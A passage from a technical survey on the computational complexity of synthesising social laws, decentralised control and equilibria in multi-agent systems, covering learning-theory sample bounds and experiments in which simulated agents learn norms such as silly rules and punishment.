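All of these methods need a complete model of how the agents can behave. Dell'Anna and colleagues instead start from recordings of behaviour, each labelled by whether the system met its objective. In their traffic example, the objective is to avoid collisions. A norm that forbids collisions is useless because no driver directly controls whether one happens, but if collisions in the recordings follow high speeds, a norm can forbid high speeds. Each norm they consider has a condition that switches it on, a state that it forbids, and a deadline that switches it off. A norm fits the data if every recording that fails the objective violates it and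 no other recording does.

Finding such a norm is NP-complete, even if the norm requires a state instead of forbidding one. The proof again starts from 3-SAT, but the true-or-false choices now determine which states count as the deadline. Each clause has a good recording in which the norm switches on, three states follow, one for each literal, and then the forbidden state occurs. The recording obeys the norm only if at least one of those three states counts as a deadline, just as a clause is true only if at least one of its literals is. Changing an existing norm as little as possible to fit the data is also NP-complete. For some sets of recordings, no norm of this form fits. For example, no combination of condition, forbidden state and deadline can distinguish a good sequence s₁, s₂, s₃ from a bad sequence s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃.

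This result is relevant to comparing hand-written and learned rules because a program extracts the rule from data, much as a training procedure does, instead of a designer inventing it. The search is still hard in the worst case.

### Paying agents to accept a law

In most of these problems, the agents obey whatever law the designer picks. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) drops that assumption, and the designer pays agents to comply. Giving up a forbidden action has a cost that only the agent knows, and the agent may exaggerate it to get more compensation. The designer assigns a value to each desired property of the system, stated in ATL, and wants the law with the highest profit, which is the law's value minus the payments.

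In Wu and colleagues' example, two agents share a storage device, and the system has five states. Each agent has two possible actions in four of the states and one in the fifth. A law may not take away an agent's last action, which leaves 3⁸ = 6,561 possible laws. Wu and colleagues list eight of them. Each forbidden action costs 10 for one agent and 15 for the other. A law that stops each agent from writing while the other has control costs 25 and achieves properties worth 90, for a profit of 65. A stricter law that also requires whichever agent has control to write at once costs 50 and achieves properties worth 106, for a profit of only 56.

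Those figures assume that the designer knows the costs. If the designer has to ask the agents for them, the mechanism chooses the law using a higher "virtual" cost in place of each reported one, to account for the payments needed to make honesty worthwhile. For a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, the virtual cost is double the reported one. The two laws would then score 40 and 6. After choosing a law, the mechanism calculates how high each agent's reported cost could have been before it would have chosen a law that forbids fewer of that agent's actions. The payments depend on these thresholds. An agent's report can affect which law is chosen but not the thresholds, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

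Choosing the best law in this setting is FP^NP-complete. Wu and colleagues translate the problem into an integer linear program, a list of yes-or-no variables and linear inequalities, so that they can use the mature commercial software that industry uses for large scheduling and planning problems. The translation takes time polynomial in the number of states, the number of transitions and the length of the objectives. However, every joint action in every state is a separate transition. Eight players with seven actions each would produce 5.8 million transitions per state, so the program could be too large even to write out.

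### Two agents who cannot compare notes

A law leaves each agent to plan for itself. If the designer wants to find the complete joint policy instead, the difficulty depends heavily on what the agents can see. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy for a single agent that sees the whole state takes time polynomial in the number of states. If the agent gets only partial observations and has a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

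Adding a second agent makes the search harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies a team whose members share one reward but must each act only on their own observations. Finding the best joint policy for a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it, whether or not P equals NP.

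Suppose a very small team has two agents, each with three actions and two possible observations. Each agent's policy needs one entry for every sequence of observations the agent might have received so far.

| Steps | Entries in each agent's policy | Possible joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

Bernstein and colleagues use a tiling puzzle to prove that the search is hard even for cleverer methods. A large count of possible policies would not prove this, just as the number of branches did not for the lookahead. The puzzle asks whether tiles of a few given types can cover a huge board without neighbouring tiles clashing. Its description is short because it gives the board's size only as a number. In the proof, each agent privately receives the coordinates of one square and has to name the tile for it. The team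 loses if both agents got the same square and named different tiles, or if they got neighbouring squares and named tiles that clash. Neither agent knows which square the other got. They can be sure of never losing only if both follow the same correct tiling of the entire board, so a perfect joint policy contains the solution to an exponentially large puzzle.

The difficulty comes from the agents' private information. If the agents could share all their observations instantly and at no cost, a single planner could decide for both, and the problem would belong to the single-agent complexity classes (although the planner would have to choose among joint actions). Accepting a slightly worse policy does not generally help, because even a joint policy that is guaranteed to come close to the best is NEXP-hard to find (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, 2003).

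The problem is easier when the agents are independent. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, consider agents that each see their own part of the state completely and cannot affect the other's part, so that only the shared reward connects them. An agent then learns nothing useful about its partner from past observations, so its policy needs an entry only for each local state at each step, not for each sequence of observations. This reduces the problem's complexity to NP-complete. Robots come close to this case when they work in separate zones, but not when they have to squeeze past each other in the same aisle.

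### Opponents in full view

Chess and Go have two players, no hidden information and no chance. Theorists generalise them to n by n boards, so that the input can grow, and ask whether a given player can force a win from a given position. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete for chess. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under rules that forbid immediately retaking a single stone but allow longer cycles.

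These theorems rule out any program that plays generalised chess both perfectly and quickly on boards of every size. So no set of rules that a computer can apply quickly will give perfect play on all of them, whoever writes the rules. Rules that play well but imperfectly remain possible. The results on social laws do not impose this limit, because a useful law may be short and quick to follow even if it was hard to find.

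The theorems do not rule out solving a particular board. Robson also showed that generalised checkers is EXPTIME-complete, but Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues reported in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play on the ordinary board ends in a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, close to the 6.0 × 10²⁰ position states of the eight-player foraging game. The proof did not have to cover them all, because showing that a player can secure a draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Positions that could arise only after other replies can be ignored. This shortcut relies on two players with directly opposed interests who both see the whole board, so it does not apply to the eight-player foraging game.

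### When players want different things

If players have different goals, there may be no single best joint policy to search for. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, so the difficulty lies in finding one.

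Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players. Chen and Deng had shown in 2006 that the same holds for two players. Both results apply to games with a single move and no states. The problem is easier in two-player games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because linear programming can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Littman's algorithm for the soccer game relied on this.

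The payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players. For eight players with seven actions each, it holds one number per player for each of the 5,764,801 joint actions, or about 46 million in all. A method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the table therefore takes time exponential in the number of players.

One way to avoid the difficulty is to look for a weaker kind of solution, such as a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the signal. For single-move games, such equilibria are easy to compute from the payoff table. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, found that computing them in Markov games is PPAD-hard if the policy has to be stationary, meaning that it depends on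 the current state but not on the time. This holds even when there are only two players, they take turns, and the discount factor and margin of error are fixed.

They also give an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time if the policy may change from one step to the next. The time does not grow exponentially with the number of players. Such a policy is longer, with separate entries for each state at each step, but it is easier to compute than one that stays the same at every step.

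### How far the worst case reaches

The theorems show that search is already hard with one or two agents, although the common argument is that it becomes hopeless as players multiply. The states of a single agent are enough to make useful laws hard to find. Decentralised control becomes much harder when a second agent is added, but further agents do not move it into a harder complexity class. Nash equilibria and stationary equilibria of Markov games are also hard to compute with two players. In nearly every case, the effect of adding players is to lengthen the description of the game, so even a fast method takes longer.

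Real systems may not resemble the worst case. In the system built from 3-SAT, actions work only if the law forbids their opposites, and no real warehouse is designed that way. Programs for satisfiability and integer programming regularly solve large industrial instances of NP-complete problems, so "NP-complete" should not be read as "impossible". Their success is less reassuring for EXPTIME-complete or NEXP-complete problems, because the answers can be exponentially long and even a fast solver would have to write them out.

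Shoham and Tennenholtz also point out that a designer computes a law once, before the agents start work, whereas agents plan all the time. A search that takes a month may be acceptable if the law is then used for years. But they add that an exponential lower bound would limit the size of the systems anyone could handle, even with plenty of time, and that the law lasts only as long as the system stays the same. In warehouses like those of Krnjaic and colleagues, each new layout could require another month of searching.

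A designer can also search for a rule without simulating everything the agents might do. Shoham and Tennenholtz give the example of keeping to the right, whose benefit anyone can establish without working out any driver's route. Their own traffic laws are not optimal and did not need to be. The hardness results apply to a method that must find a solution whenever one exists, on every possible system, and the designer of one warehouse needs far less than that.

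## How learning avoids listing the states, and what it still pays for

A training procedure also searches for a policy, but three mechanisms let it do so without a list of the game's states. Sampling limits the learner to states that come up in play. Function approximation uses the same parameters for many states, so what is learned in one state carries over to others. Decentralisation lets each player learn about its own actions instead of the joint actions.

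A method can use one of these without the others. Littman's soccer learners used only sampling, since they stored their results in a table with an entry for every pair of moves in every state. Köster and colleagues' foraging agents use all three.

Sampling alone reaches only a small fraction of the states in a large game. A billion steps of the foraging game, or a million episodes, visit at most a billion states, about one in 600 billion of the eight-player position states. A learner that uses a table would have no data on the rest. Sampling alone is enough only if play keeps returning to a small set of states.

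### One update to a policy

Many learned policies come from a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy a little after each stretch of play. In its basic form, which Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, the update for one action is

θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a | o)

θ is the policy's parameters, o is what the player observed, a is the action it took, and π(a | o) is the policy's probability of taking that action given that observation. G is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, and the baseline b estimates the usual G after that observation. The learning rate η sets the step size. The last term, ∇ log π(a | o), is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how fast the logarithm of the probability rises as that parameter rises. If the player did better than usual, G − b is positive and the update makes the action more likely.

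Suppose a player has seven actions and a numerical preference for each. The probability of an action is e raised to its preference, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all seven. All the preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 1/7, or 14.3%. The player moves up and earns G = 12, where it usually earns b = 10. The slope is 6/7 for the preference for "up" and −1/7 for each of the others. With η = 0.1, the preference for "up" rises by 0.1 × (12 − 10) × 6/7 ≈ 0.17 and the others fall by about 0.03. The probability of moving up rises to 16.9%. If the player had earned only 8, that probability would have fallen to 12.0%.

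The formula contains no transition probabilities and no list of states. The other players' actions and luck enter only through their effect on G, so a single update can easily push the policy the wrong way. Averaged over many episodes, the updates point in the direction that raises the player's expected reward fastest, provided the other players keep their policies fixed. Even then, the policy may settle where no small change helps, although a very different policy would be better.

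Köster and colleagues reduced the noise by running 64 copies of the game at once and updating on batches of 16 sequences of 100 steps each. The policy playing in these copies can lag slightly behind the one being trained, so the updates use importance weights to correct for the difference.

### 190,000 weights and 10²⁰ position states

In a neural network, the parameters θ are the weights and the preferences are the output. Köster and colleagues published the layer sizes of their agents' network but not the total number of weights. The counts below are calculated from those sizes and assume seven actions. They exclude any weights used only for an auxiliary training objective.

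| Part of the network | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Colour filter, from 3 colour values per pixel to 6 | 3 × 6 + 6 | 24 |
| First layer of 64 units | 15 × 15 × 6 × 64 + 64 | 86,464 |
| Second layer of 64 units | 64 × 64 + 64 | 4,160 |
| Memory of 128 units (an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next) | 4 × (128 × (64 + 128) + 128) | 98,816 |
| Output for the seven actions | 128 × 7 + 7 | 903 |
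| Output for the estimated value | 128 + 1 | 129 |
| Total | | 190,496 |

The eight-player game has 6.0 × 10²⁰ position states, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ for each weight in the network. The network's input covers only a window of the grid, so it is fairer to compare the number of weights with the number of possible observations. Other players can appear in the window in about 5 × 10¹² ways, which is still about 26 million per weight.

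Learning avoids listing every state partly because of how the designers set up the agent's view. The window is always centred on the player, so a berry two squares ahead looks the same anywhere on the map. The colour filter applies the same 24 weights to all 225 pixels, so whatever it learns about telling purple from blue applies across the whole window. However, the first large layer has separate weights for each pixel, so the network has to learn from examples that a poisonous berry on the left is as bad as one on the right.

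Decentralisation also keeps the network small. The output layer for one player's seven actions has 903 weights, or 129 for each action. At the same rate, a single controller with a separate output for each of the 5,764,801 joint actions would need about 744 million weights in its output layer.

A small network can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible policies. If each weight takes 32 bits, the network holds about 6 million bits, while an arbitrary table of actions for the position states would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ bits. Function approximation and short hand-written rules therefore both rely on there being a good policy that is regular enough to fit. The network is far longer than the robot traffic laws, but it has the advantage that nobody had to devise its contents.

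### Why a centralised learner pays for every joint action

Theorists measure the experience that learning requires by its sample complexity, the number of samples that is enough to find a nearly correct solution with high probability. The bounds below use the following symbols:

- S is the number of states, and H is the number of steps in an episode.
- m is the number of players, Aᵢ is the number of actions available to player i, and A is the largest of these numbers.
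- ε is the error tolerance, meaning the most that any player could still gain in expected total reward by deviating. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the total is at most H.

All the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct method. A central learner has a simulator that it can start from any state with any joint action. It tries every combination of state, joint action and step many times, records how often each next state follows, and computes an equilibrium of the game it has estimated. There are S × H × A₁A₂…Aₘ combinations, and about H³/ε² trials of each are enough, for a total of about SH⁴A₁A₂…Aₘ/ε².

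The product of the action counts appears because the method assumes nothing about how actions combine. If one player changes action, the resulting state might be completely different, so the learner has to try each joint action separately. The product grows exponentially with the number of players, a problem theorists call the curse of multiagents. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *V-Learning* that ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions.

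### V-learning

The algorithm that Jin and colleagues propose, V-learning, replaces the product with the largest single action count. For each state and step, a player stores an estimate V of the state's value, a count of its visits, and a probability for each of its own actions. It stores nothing about joint actions. Each time the player reaches a state, it does three things:

1. It picks an action using the current probabilities, then observes its own reward r and the next state.
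2. It replaces V with (1 − α)V + α(r + V′ + β), capped at the most it could still earn. V′ is the estimated value of the next state, and β is a bonus for states it has rarely visited. On the t-th visit, α = (H + 1)/(H + t). If H = 10, α is 1 on the first visit, 0.55 on the tenth and 0.1 on the hundredth.
3. It passes the action and its result to an adversarial bandit algorithm, which adjusts the action probabilities for that state and step.

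An adversarial bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of actions and learns only the result of the action it chose. In the long run, its average result is nearly as good as that of the best single action in hindsight, even if an opponent sets the results. A player needs this "no-regret" guarantee when the other players keep changing their behaviour. In games with a single move, if all players use such algorithms for T rounds, their joint play comes within about 1/√T of a coarse correlated equilibrium, as *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) recounts. V-learning runs one bandit algorithm for each state and step, and links them through the value estimates.

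The number of trials a bandit algorithm needs grows with the player's own action count. All players learn from the same episodes, so the player with the most actions determines how many episodes the group needs. Adding another player with seven actions does not change the main term of the bound on episodes.

The table also includes Li and colleagues' Q-FTRL algorithm, as presented by Chen and colleagues. It uses a simulator but adaptively chooses which joint actions to try, so the number of samples it needs depends on the sum of the players' action counts. The last column gives the part of each bound that comes from the actions when each player has seven.

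| Method | What it finds | Bound | Unit | Factor from the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the whole game | Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium | SH⁴A₁A₂…Aₘ/ε² | simulator samples | 5,764,801 for eight players |
| Q-FTRL | coarse correlated equilibrium | SH⁴(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε² | simulator samples | 56 for eight players |
| V-learning | coarse correlated equilibrium | SH⁵A/ε² | episodes | 7 for any number of players |
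| V-learning with a stronger bandit algorithm | correlated equilibrium | SH⁵A²/ε² | episodes | 49 for any number of players |
| V-learning, two players with opposed interests | Nash equilibrium | SH⁵A/ε² | episodes | 7 |

Episodes and simulator samples are not interchangeable units. An episode contains H steps, and a learner that plays episodes has to reach each state through play, while a simulator can start from any state.

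The policy that V-learning returns is unwieldy. Each player keeps its action probabilities from all past episodes and, during play, picks at random which episode's probabilities to use. The players share a random seed so that they all pick the same episodes. Their actions therefore depend on the states they have already passed through as well as the current one. Storing the policy takes space proportional to both the number of training episodes and the sum of the players' action counts, whereas a table of joint probabilities would need space proportional to the product of those counts.

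### What each equilibrium guarantees

In a Nash equilibrium the players act independently, while in the two kinds of correlated equilibrium a shared signal coordinates them. These two differ in when a player may decide to disobey the signal.

Suppose two robots meet repeatedly at a junction. A robot earns 1 for crossing alone, 0 for waiting, −1 for reversing and −10 for a collision. On 45% of turns a signal tells the first robot to cross and the second to wait, on 45% it does the opposite, and on 10% it tells both to reverse. If both robots always obey, each earns 0.35 per turn on average. If one robot instead committed beforehand to ignoring the signal while the other obeyed, its best choice would be to always wait, which earns 0. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium.

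It is not a correlated equilibrium, which would require that a robot gain nothing by disobeying even after it receives its instruction. A robot told to reverse knows that the other is reversing too, so it would earn 1 by crossing instead. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the V-learning guarantee that needs the fewest samples with many players is also the weakest of the three.

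None of the three guarantees a good result for the group. If two robots each earn one point when both keep left and two points when both keep right, both keeping left is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither robot gains by switching alone.

### Replacing the table with features

V-learning still stores an entry for every state, which rules out games such as Go, with up to 3³⁶¹ board positions. Earlier theory for large state spaces used function approximation, but it approximated the value of each joint action. In the basic case, where those values are stored in a table, the table's size again grew with the product of the players' action counts. Practitioners had meanwhile found that players could learn well with networks that took in each player's own actions but not the other players'. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, call this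 surprising, because such a network has no input showing when the other players change their policies.

In one model, each player describes a state and one of its own actions by numerical features. It estimates the action's value as a weighted sum of these features, averaging over what the other players currently do. An algorithm for this model finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in about m⁴H¹⁰d⁴/ε⁴ episodes, where d is the largest number of features that any player uses. This bound does not include the number of states S or the product of the players' action counts. Finding a correlated equilibrium takes more episodes by a factor of A.

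The algorithm uses policy replay to handle changing co-players. It keeps every earlier joint policy and plays them all again in each round to collect new data, because old data would be misleading about how the other players behave now. In the same year, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) independently combined V-learning with policy replay in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*. Their version needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴, so halving the error ε requires four times as many episodes instead of 16. However, their bound depends on the number of actions, while Cui and colleagues' bound for coarse correlated equilibria does not.

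Both results assume that the features can express the relevant values, including those that arise as the other players adopt new policies. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption works only for a restricted class of policies. If the players may use any policy, it makes the game "essentially tabular". A table is a special case with one feature per state-action pair, so d = SA. Cui and colleagues' bound then grows with the fourth power of the number of states, which is worse than V-learning's. They give a separate algorithm for tables, with a bound of H⁶S²A/ε².

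These bounds also far exceed practical amounts of training. For an episode of 1,000 steps, H¹⁰ is 10³⁰. The theorems establish that the amount of training needed need not grow exponentially with the number of players, but they don't explain why training works in practice. They also mostly concern weighted sums of fixed features, while a neural network learns its own features. Wang and colleagues' second algorithm allows more general function approximation, but it guarantees only that no player can gain by switching to another policy within a limited class.

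Recent work extends these results to simulators that may be wrong. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives each player a guarantee for the worst case among all transition probabilities close to the simulator's. The number of samples needed depends on the largest action count of any player, not the product of all players' action counts, but it still grows in proportion to S. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) uses features to remove the dependence on S as well. These guarantees address a weakness that learned policies share with hand-written laws, whose safety proofs fail if the designer is wrong about what actions do.

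### What experience still costs

Without features or some other structure, the number of samples a learner needs grows with the number of states. Chen and colleagues prove that there are games in which any learner with fewer than about SH⁴A/ε² simulator samples has at least a one-in-four chance of missing the error target. If S is the number of position states in the foraging game, H is 1,000 steps, A is seven actions and ε is a tolerance of 100 points out of 1,000, this is about 4 × 10²⁹ samples. The theorem concerns the hardest games of that size, and the foraging game is much more regular. A learner can exploit that regularity only if its network or features happen to suit it.

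Rare states are a separate problem. A situation that comes up once in a million steps occurs on average once in 1,000 foraging episodes, so the learner has few chances to improve its response. V-learning gives every state the highest possible value at the start and adds the bonus β, so that players seek out states they have seldom seen. This requires counting the visits to each state, which is impossible for 10²⁰ states. Cui and colleagues note that without deliberate exploration, some guarantees for policy-gradient methods contain a factor that can be arbitrarily large. The factor roughly compares how often a good policy would visit a state with how often the learner does. If the learner never visits a state that a good policy would, more training of the same kind won't help.

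Each player's environment also shifts because the other players are learning. An update that was right against earlier opponents may be wrong against current ones, and the usual proofs that single-agent learning converges no longer apply. V-learning avoids this problem partly because every player runs the same kind of algorithm. Wang and colleagues point to a lower bound showing that, against an arbitrary opponent in a Markov game, a learner's shortfall compared with the best fixed policy can be exponential in the length of the episode. In the foraging experiments, each episode used eight players from a population of 12, so a learner met many different groups of players who were all still learning.

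Delayed effects make it hard to tell which action caused a reward or loss. In the standard foraging game, poison takes effect 100 steps after a player eats the poisonous berry, and from then on each berry earns 1 point instead of 4. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, so when the player eats the poisonous berry, each later loss of 3 points counts as at most 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.1. The player has usually eaten many other berries before the poison takes effect. The training sequences are also only 100 steps long, so eating the poisonous berry and receiving the first reduced reward never fall in the same sequence. The agent can link the two only through its network's memory and value estimates. In groups without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry.

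Sharing a reward adds a similar difficulty, because each player has to work out how much it contributed. One principled answer, the Shapley value, averages a player's contribution over all the groups it might have joined. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, call computing this average prohibitive in large games. With eight players there are 2⁸ = 256 possible groups, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰.

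### From eight agents to ten thousand

A common way to train more agents is parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network but each feeds it its own observations. The 12 foraging learners each had their own network, for a total of about 2.3 million weights. A shared network would have kept the total at 190,496 for any number of agents, and each agent would have learned from every agent's experience. Parameter sharing suits agents with similar jobs. If their roles differ, the network needs an input that identifies the agent's role.

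Sharing weights does not simplify the situation each agent faces. A common way to handle this is to train with information about all the agents, then let each one act on its own observations. According to *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such work has mostly dealt with tens of agents, because the environment shifts more as their number grows. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) reports that engineers of large commercial systems, such as advertising auctions and traffic routing, usually take a cruder approach, optimising each agent separately and treating all the others as a fixed part of its surroundings.

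In mean-field methods, an agent responds to the proportion of agents in each situation instead of tracking each agent individually. If 1,000 drivers each choose between two routes, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ joint choices but only 1,001 possible values for the number of drivers on the first route. The method borrows from statistical physics, where the average effect of many similar particles can be used in place of their individual effects. In the cooperative version that Carmona and Laurière study, a central planner learns one policy for the whole population.

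Even the summary can take a very large number of values. With ten routes instead of two, 1,000 drivers can split in about 3 × 10²¹ ways. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* therefore compresses the summary into a few learned numbers. In a single-step routing game, networks with this compression predicted rewards better and learned policies closer to equilibrium than networks of the same size without it.

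*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) has the largest population in this recent work, 10,000 agents in a simulated battle. It trained policies from recorded play, using a subset of the agents. The normalised score was 78.2% with 25 training agents, 84.7% with 50, 86.1% with 100 and 86.5% with 200, while computing time per pass through the data rose fivefold. Over five runs, the differences between 50, 100 and 200 agents were too small to distinguish from chance. In this one game, training with 50 to 100 agents was therefore enough for a population at least 100 times larger.

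Mean-field methods can handle 10,000 agents more easily than if each were a distinct individual, because they assume that agents are interchangeable and that no single agent has much effect on another. Carmona and Laurière contrast them with methods for networks, which let agents differ but require each to interact with only a few neighbours. The mean-field assumptions fit poorly with groups that have norms, because agents sanction individual offenders, and an agent can't tell from the proportion of offenders in the population whether a particular neighbour is one of them.

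### Why the hardness results still apply

The proofs that finding good laws and joint policies is hard apply to every algorithm, including those that learn by trial and error, and successful training does not contradict them. Suppose a training method always found a useful social law quickly wherever one existed. A programmer could then turn any 3-SAT puzzle into the small system that represents it, run the training in simulation and read off the answer. The simulated experience would add no information, because the program would generate all of it from the puzzle. Training involves chance, but most researchers doubt that even randomised methods can solve NP-complete problems such as 3-SAT quickly.

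Bounds on samples do not contradict this, because they leave out computing time. The method that estimates the whole game can collect enough data to determine a Nash equilibrium, but computing that equilibrium is still usually hard. Wang and colleagues also cite a proof that the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. When there are many players, V-learning avoids both problems by learning a coarse correlated or correlated equilibrium instead.

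Even then, the difficulty of learning depends on the form of the policy. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, study games in which two players have two actions each and only one player affects the next state. Finding a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in these games if the signal's recommendations may depend only on the current state. Earlier proofs used turn-taking games, where every such equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty might have come from that equivalence. Farina and colleagues show that the problem remains hard when the two concepts differ. In the same games, learning becomes efficient if the players instead draw a shared random seed at the start that selects an entire policy for each of them. V-learning avoids the hard problem in a similar way, because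 its policies depend on the history of play.

V-learning's guarantees also assume that every player sees the full state. If players see only part of it, the hardness results for teams with private information apply. The foraging agents see only part of the state, and they use a neural network that the theorems for fixed features do not cover. No known theorem guarantees that they will reach any kind of equilibrium, so only experiments can show what they learn.

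## Experiments with simulated societies that learn norms

Two research teams with members in common have tested the hypothesis that pointless rules help a group sustain its useful ones. They tested it first with agents that followed hand-written decision rules, and then with agents that had to learn everything from pixels.

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) call a rule important if obeying it directly benefits somebody else, as with a speed limit, and silly if obeying it benefits nobody directly, as with most dress codes. Their main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. These practices are rules and not just habits, because the villagers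 mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers. Following and enforcing such rules takes effort, so it is puzzling that groups have so many of them.

### Silly rules as a source of information

In the 2019 simulation, a group starts with 100 agents, each permanently a punisher or a non-punisher. In every interaction, the program pairs two agents at random, makes one the potential victim and the other a bystander, and draws a rule from the group's rulebook. An outsider then obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when the outsider doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim's payoff doesn't change either way. Punishers give up a small amount of payoff in every interaction to signal that they are punishers. Since this signal is enough to deter the outsider, no agent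 ever has to carry out a punishment.

An agent's only decision is whether to stay in the group or leave for good with a payoff of 0. Leaving aside the signalling cost, staying pays if more than half of the members are punishers. Agents don't know the true share, so each starts with imagined counts of punishers and non-punishers and adds every new observation to them. An agent that starts with 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates the share of punishers at 60%, as does one that starts with 1.2 and 0.8. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the first agent's estimate to 59% and the second's to 40%. The second agent might still stay a little longer, because the next few interactions could show that most members are punishers.

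Silly rules give agents more observations at little risk. If 90% of interactions fall under silly rules, an agent watches nine harmless interactions for every important one, and the model adds these to the important interactions rather than replacing any. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, the disadvantage of not knowing the share of punishers shrinks to zero as the proportion of silly rules, d, approaches 1. Their proof considers an agent that watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions before deciding whether to leave. For d = 0.9999 that is 100 interactions, of which on average only 0.01 are important, so the agent gets a good estimate of the share of punishers with almost no risk of loss.

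They then ran 1,000 simulated groups for each combination of settings.

| Agents' starting estimate | True share of punishers | Effect of having many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, held firmly (30 and 20) | 60% | Harmful: as signalling gets more expensive, groups shrink and collapse more often |
| 60%, held loosely (1.2 and 0.8) | 60% | Helpful if signalling is cheap: with 90% silly rules, about three-quarters of groups survive 250 time steps, with 50 members on average |
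| 60%, held loosely (1.2 and 0.8) | 40% | Helpful if signalling is cheap: groups collapse sooner, and their members are better off outside |

The harm in the first case is easy to calculate. With 60% punishers, a victim under an important rule gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. An agent is the victim half the time, so an important interaction is worth 0.1 to it. If a punisher loses 0.02 by signalling in each interaction and there are no silly rules, it loses 0.02 for each gain of 0.1. If 90% of the rules are silly, it signals in ten interactions on average for each important one, so it loses 0.2 to gain 0.1 and does better to leave. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules did collapse rapidly with this signalling loss, while those with the fewest kept their members.

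Nearly all of the behaviour in this model is hand-specified, including who punishes, how agents update their estimates and how they work out when to leave. The agents learn only one number. The rules were easy to write by hand, and would be even for a group of a million, because each agent keeps two counts and has two options. The model is this simple because it treats punishment as a fixed trait, which leaves out any difficulty in learning to punish.

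### Silly rules as practice

That difficulty is the subject of the berry-foraging game. Koster and colleagues published the fullest account in *PNAS* in 2022. It uses the set-up already described, in which eight of 12 learners play in each 1,000-step episode. One type among the 24 berries is poisonous, and eating it cuts the value of later berries from 4 points to 1 after 100 steps. Berries grow back fast enough that players need not compete for them. Training lasts about a billion steps.

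Koster and colleagues compared three conditions:

- With no rules, nothing marks a player who eats the poisonous berry.
- With the important rule, a player who eats it changes colour in the eyes of the others. The player cannot see its own mark, which disappears once somebody punishes it.
- With the silly rule, eating one particular harmless berry also marks the player, in addition to the rule about poison.

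Any player can fire a punishing beam at any other. The payoffs depend on whether the target carries a mark.

| Target | Points for the punisher | Points for the target | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked player | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked player | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The agents have to learn when it is worth firing at another player or eating a taboo berry. A player who isn't sure whether a target is marked gains on average by firing only if the chance is above 20/35, or 57%. Even a correct shot earns less than four healthy berries, so a long chase isn't worth it. Eating a taboo berry for 4 points loses points on average once the chance of a 35-point punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%, even if the berry is harmless. Untrained agents move and fire at random, so at first there is little reliable punishment to learn from.

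The time that players spent poisoned fell quickly under either set of rules, because punishment follows an offence much sooner than the poison's effects do. It never fell in groups without rules. After the initial learning, groups with rules also earned more in total than groups without them, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment.

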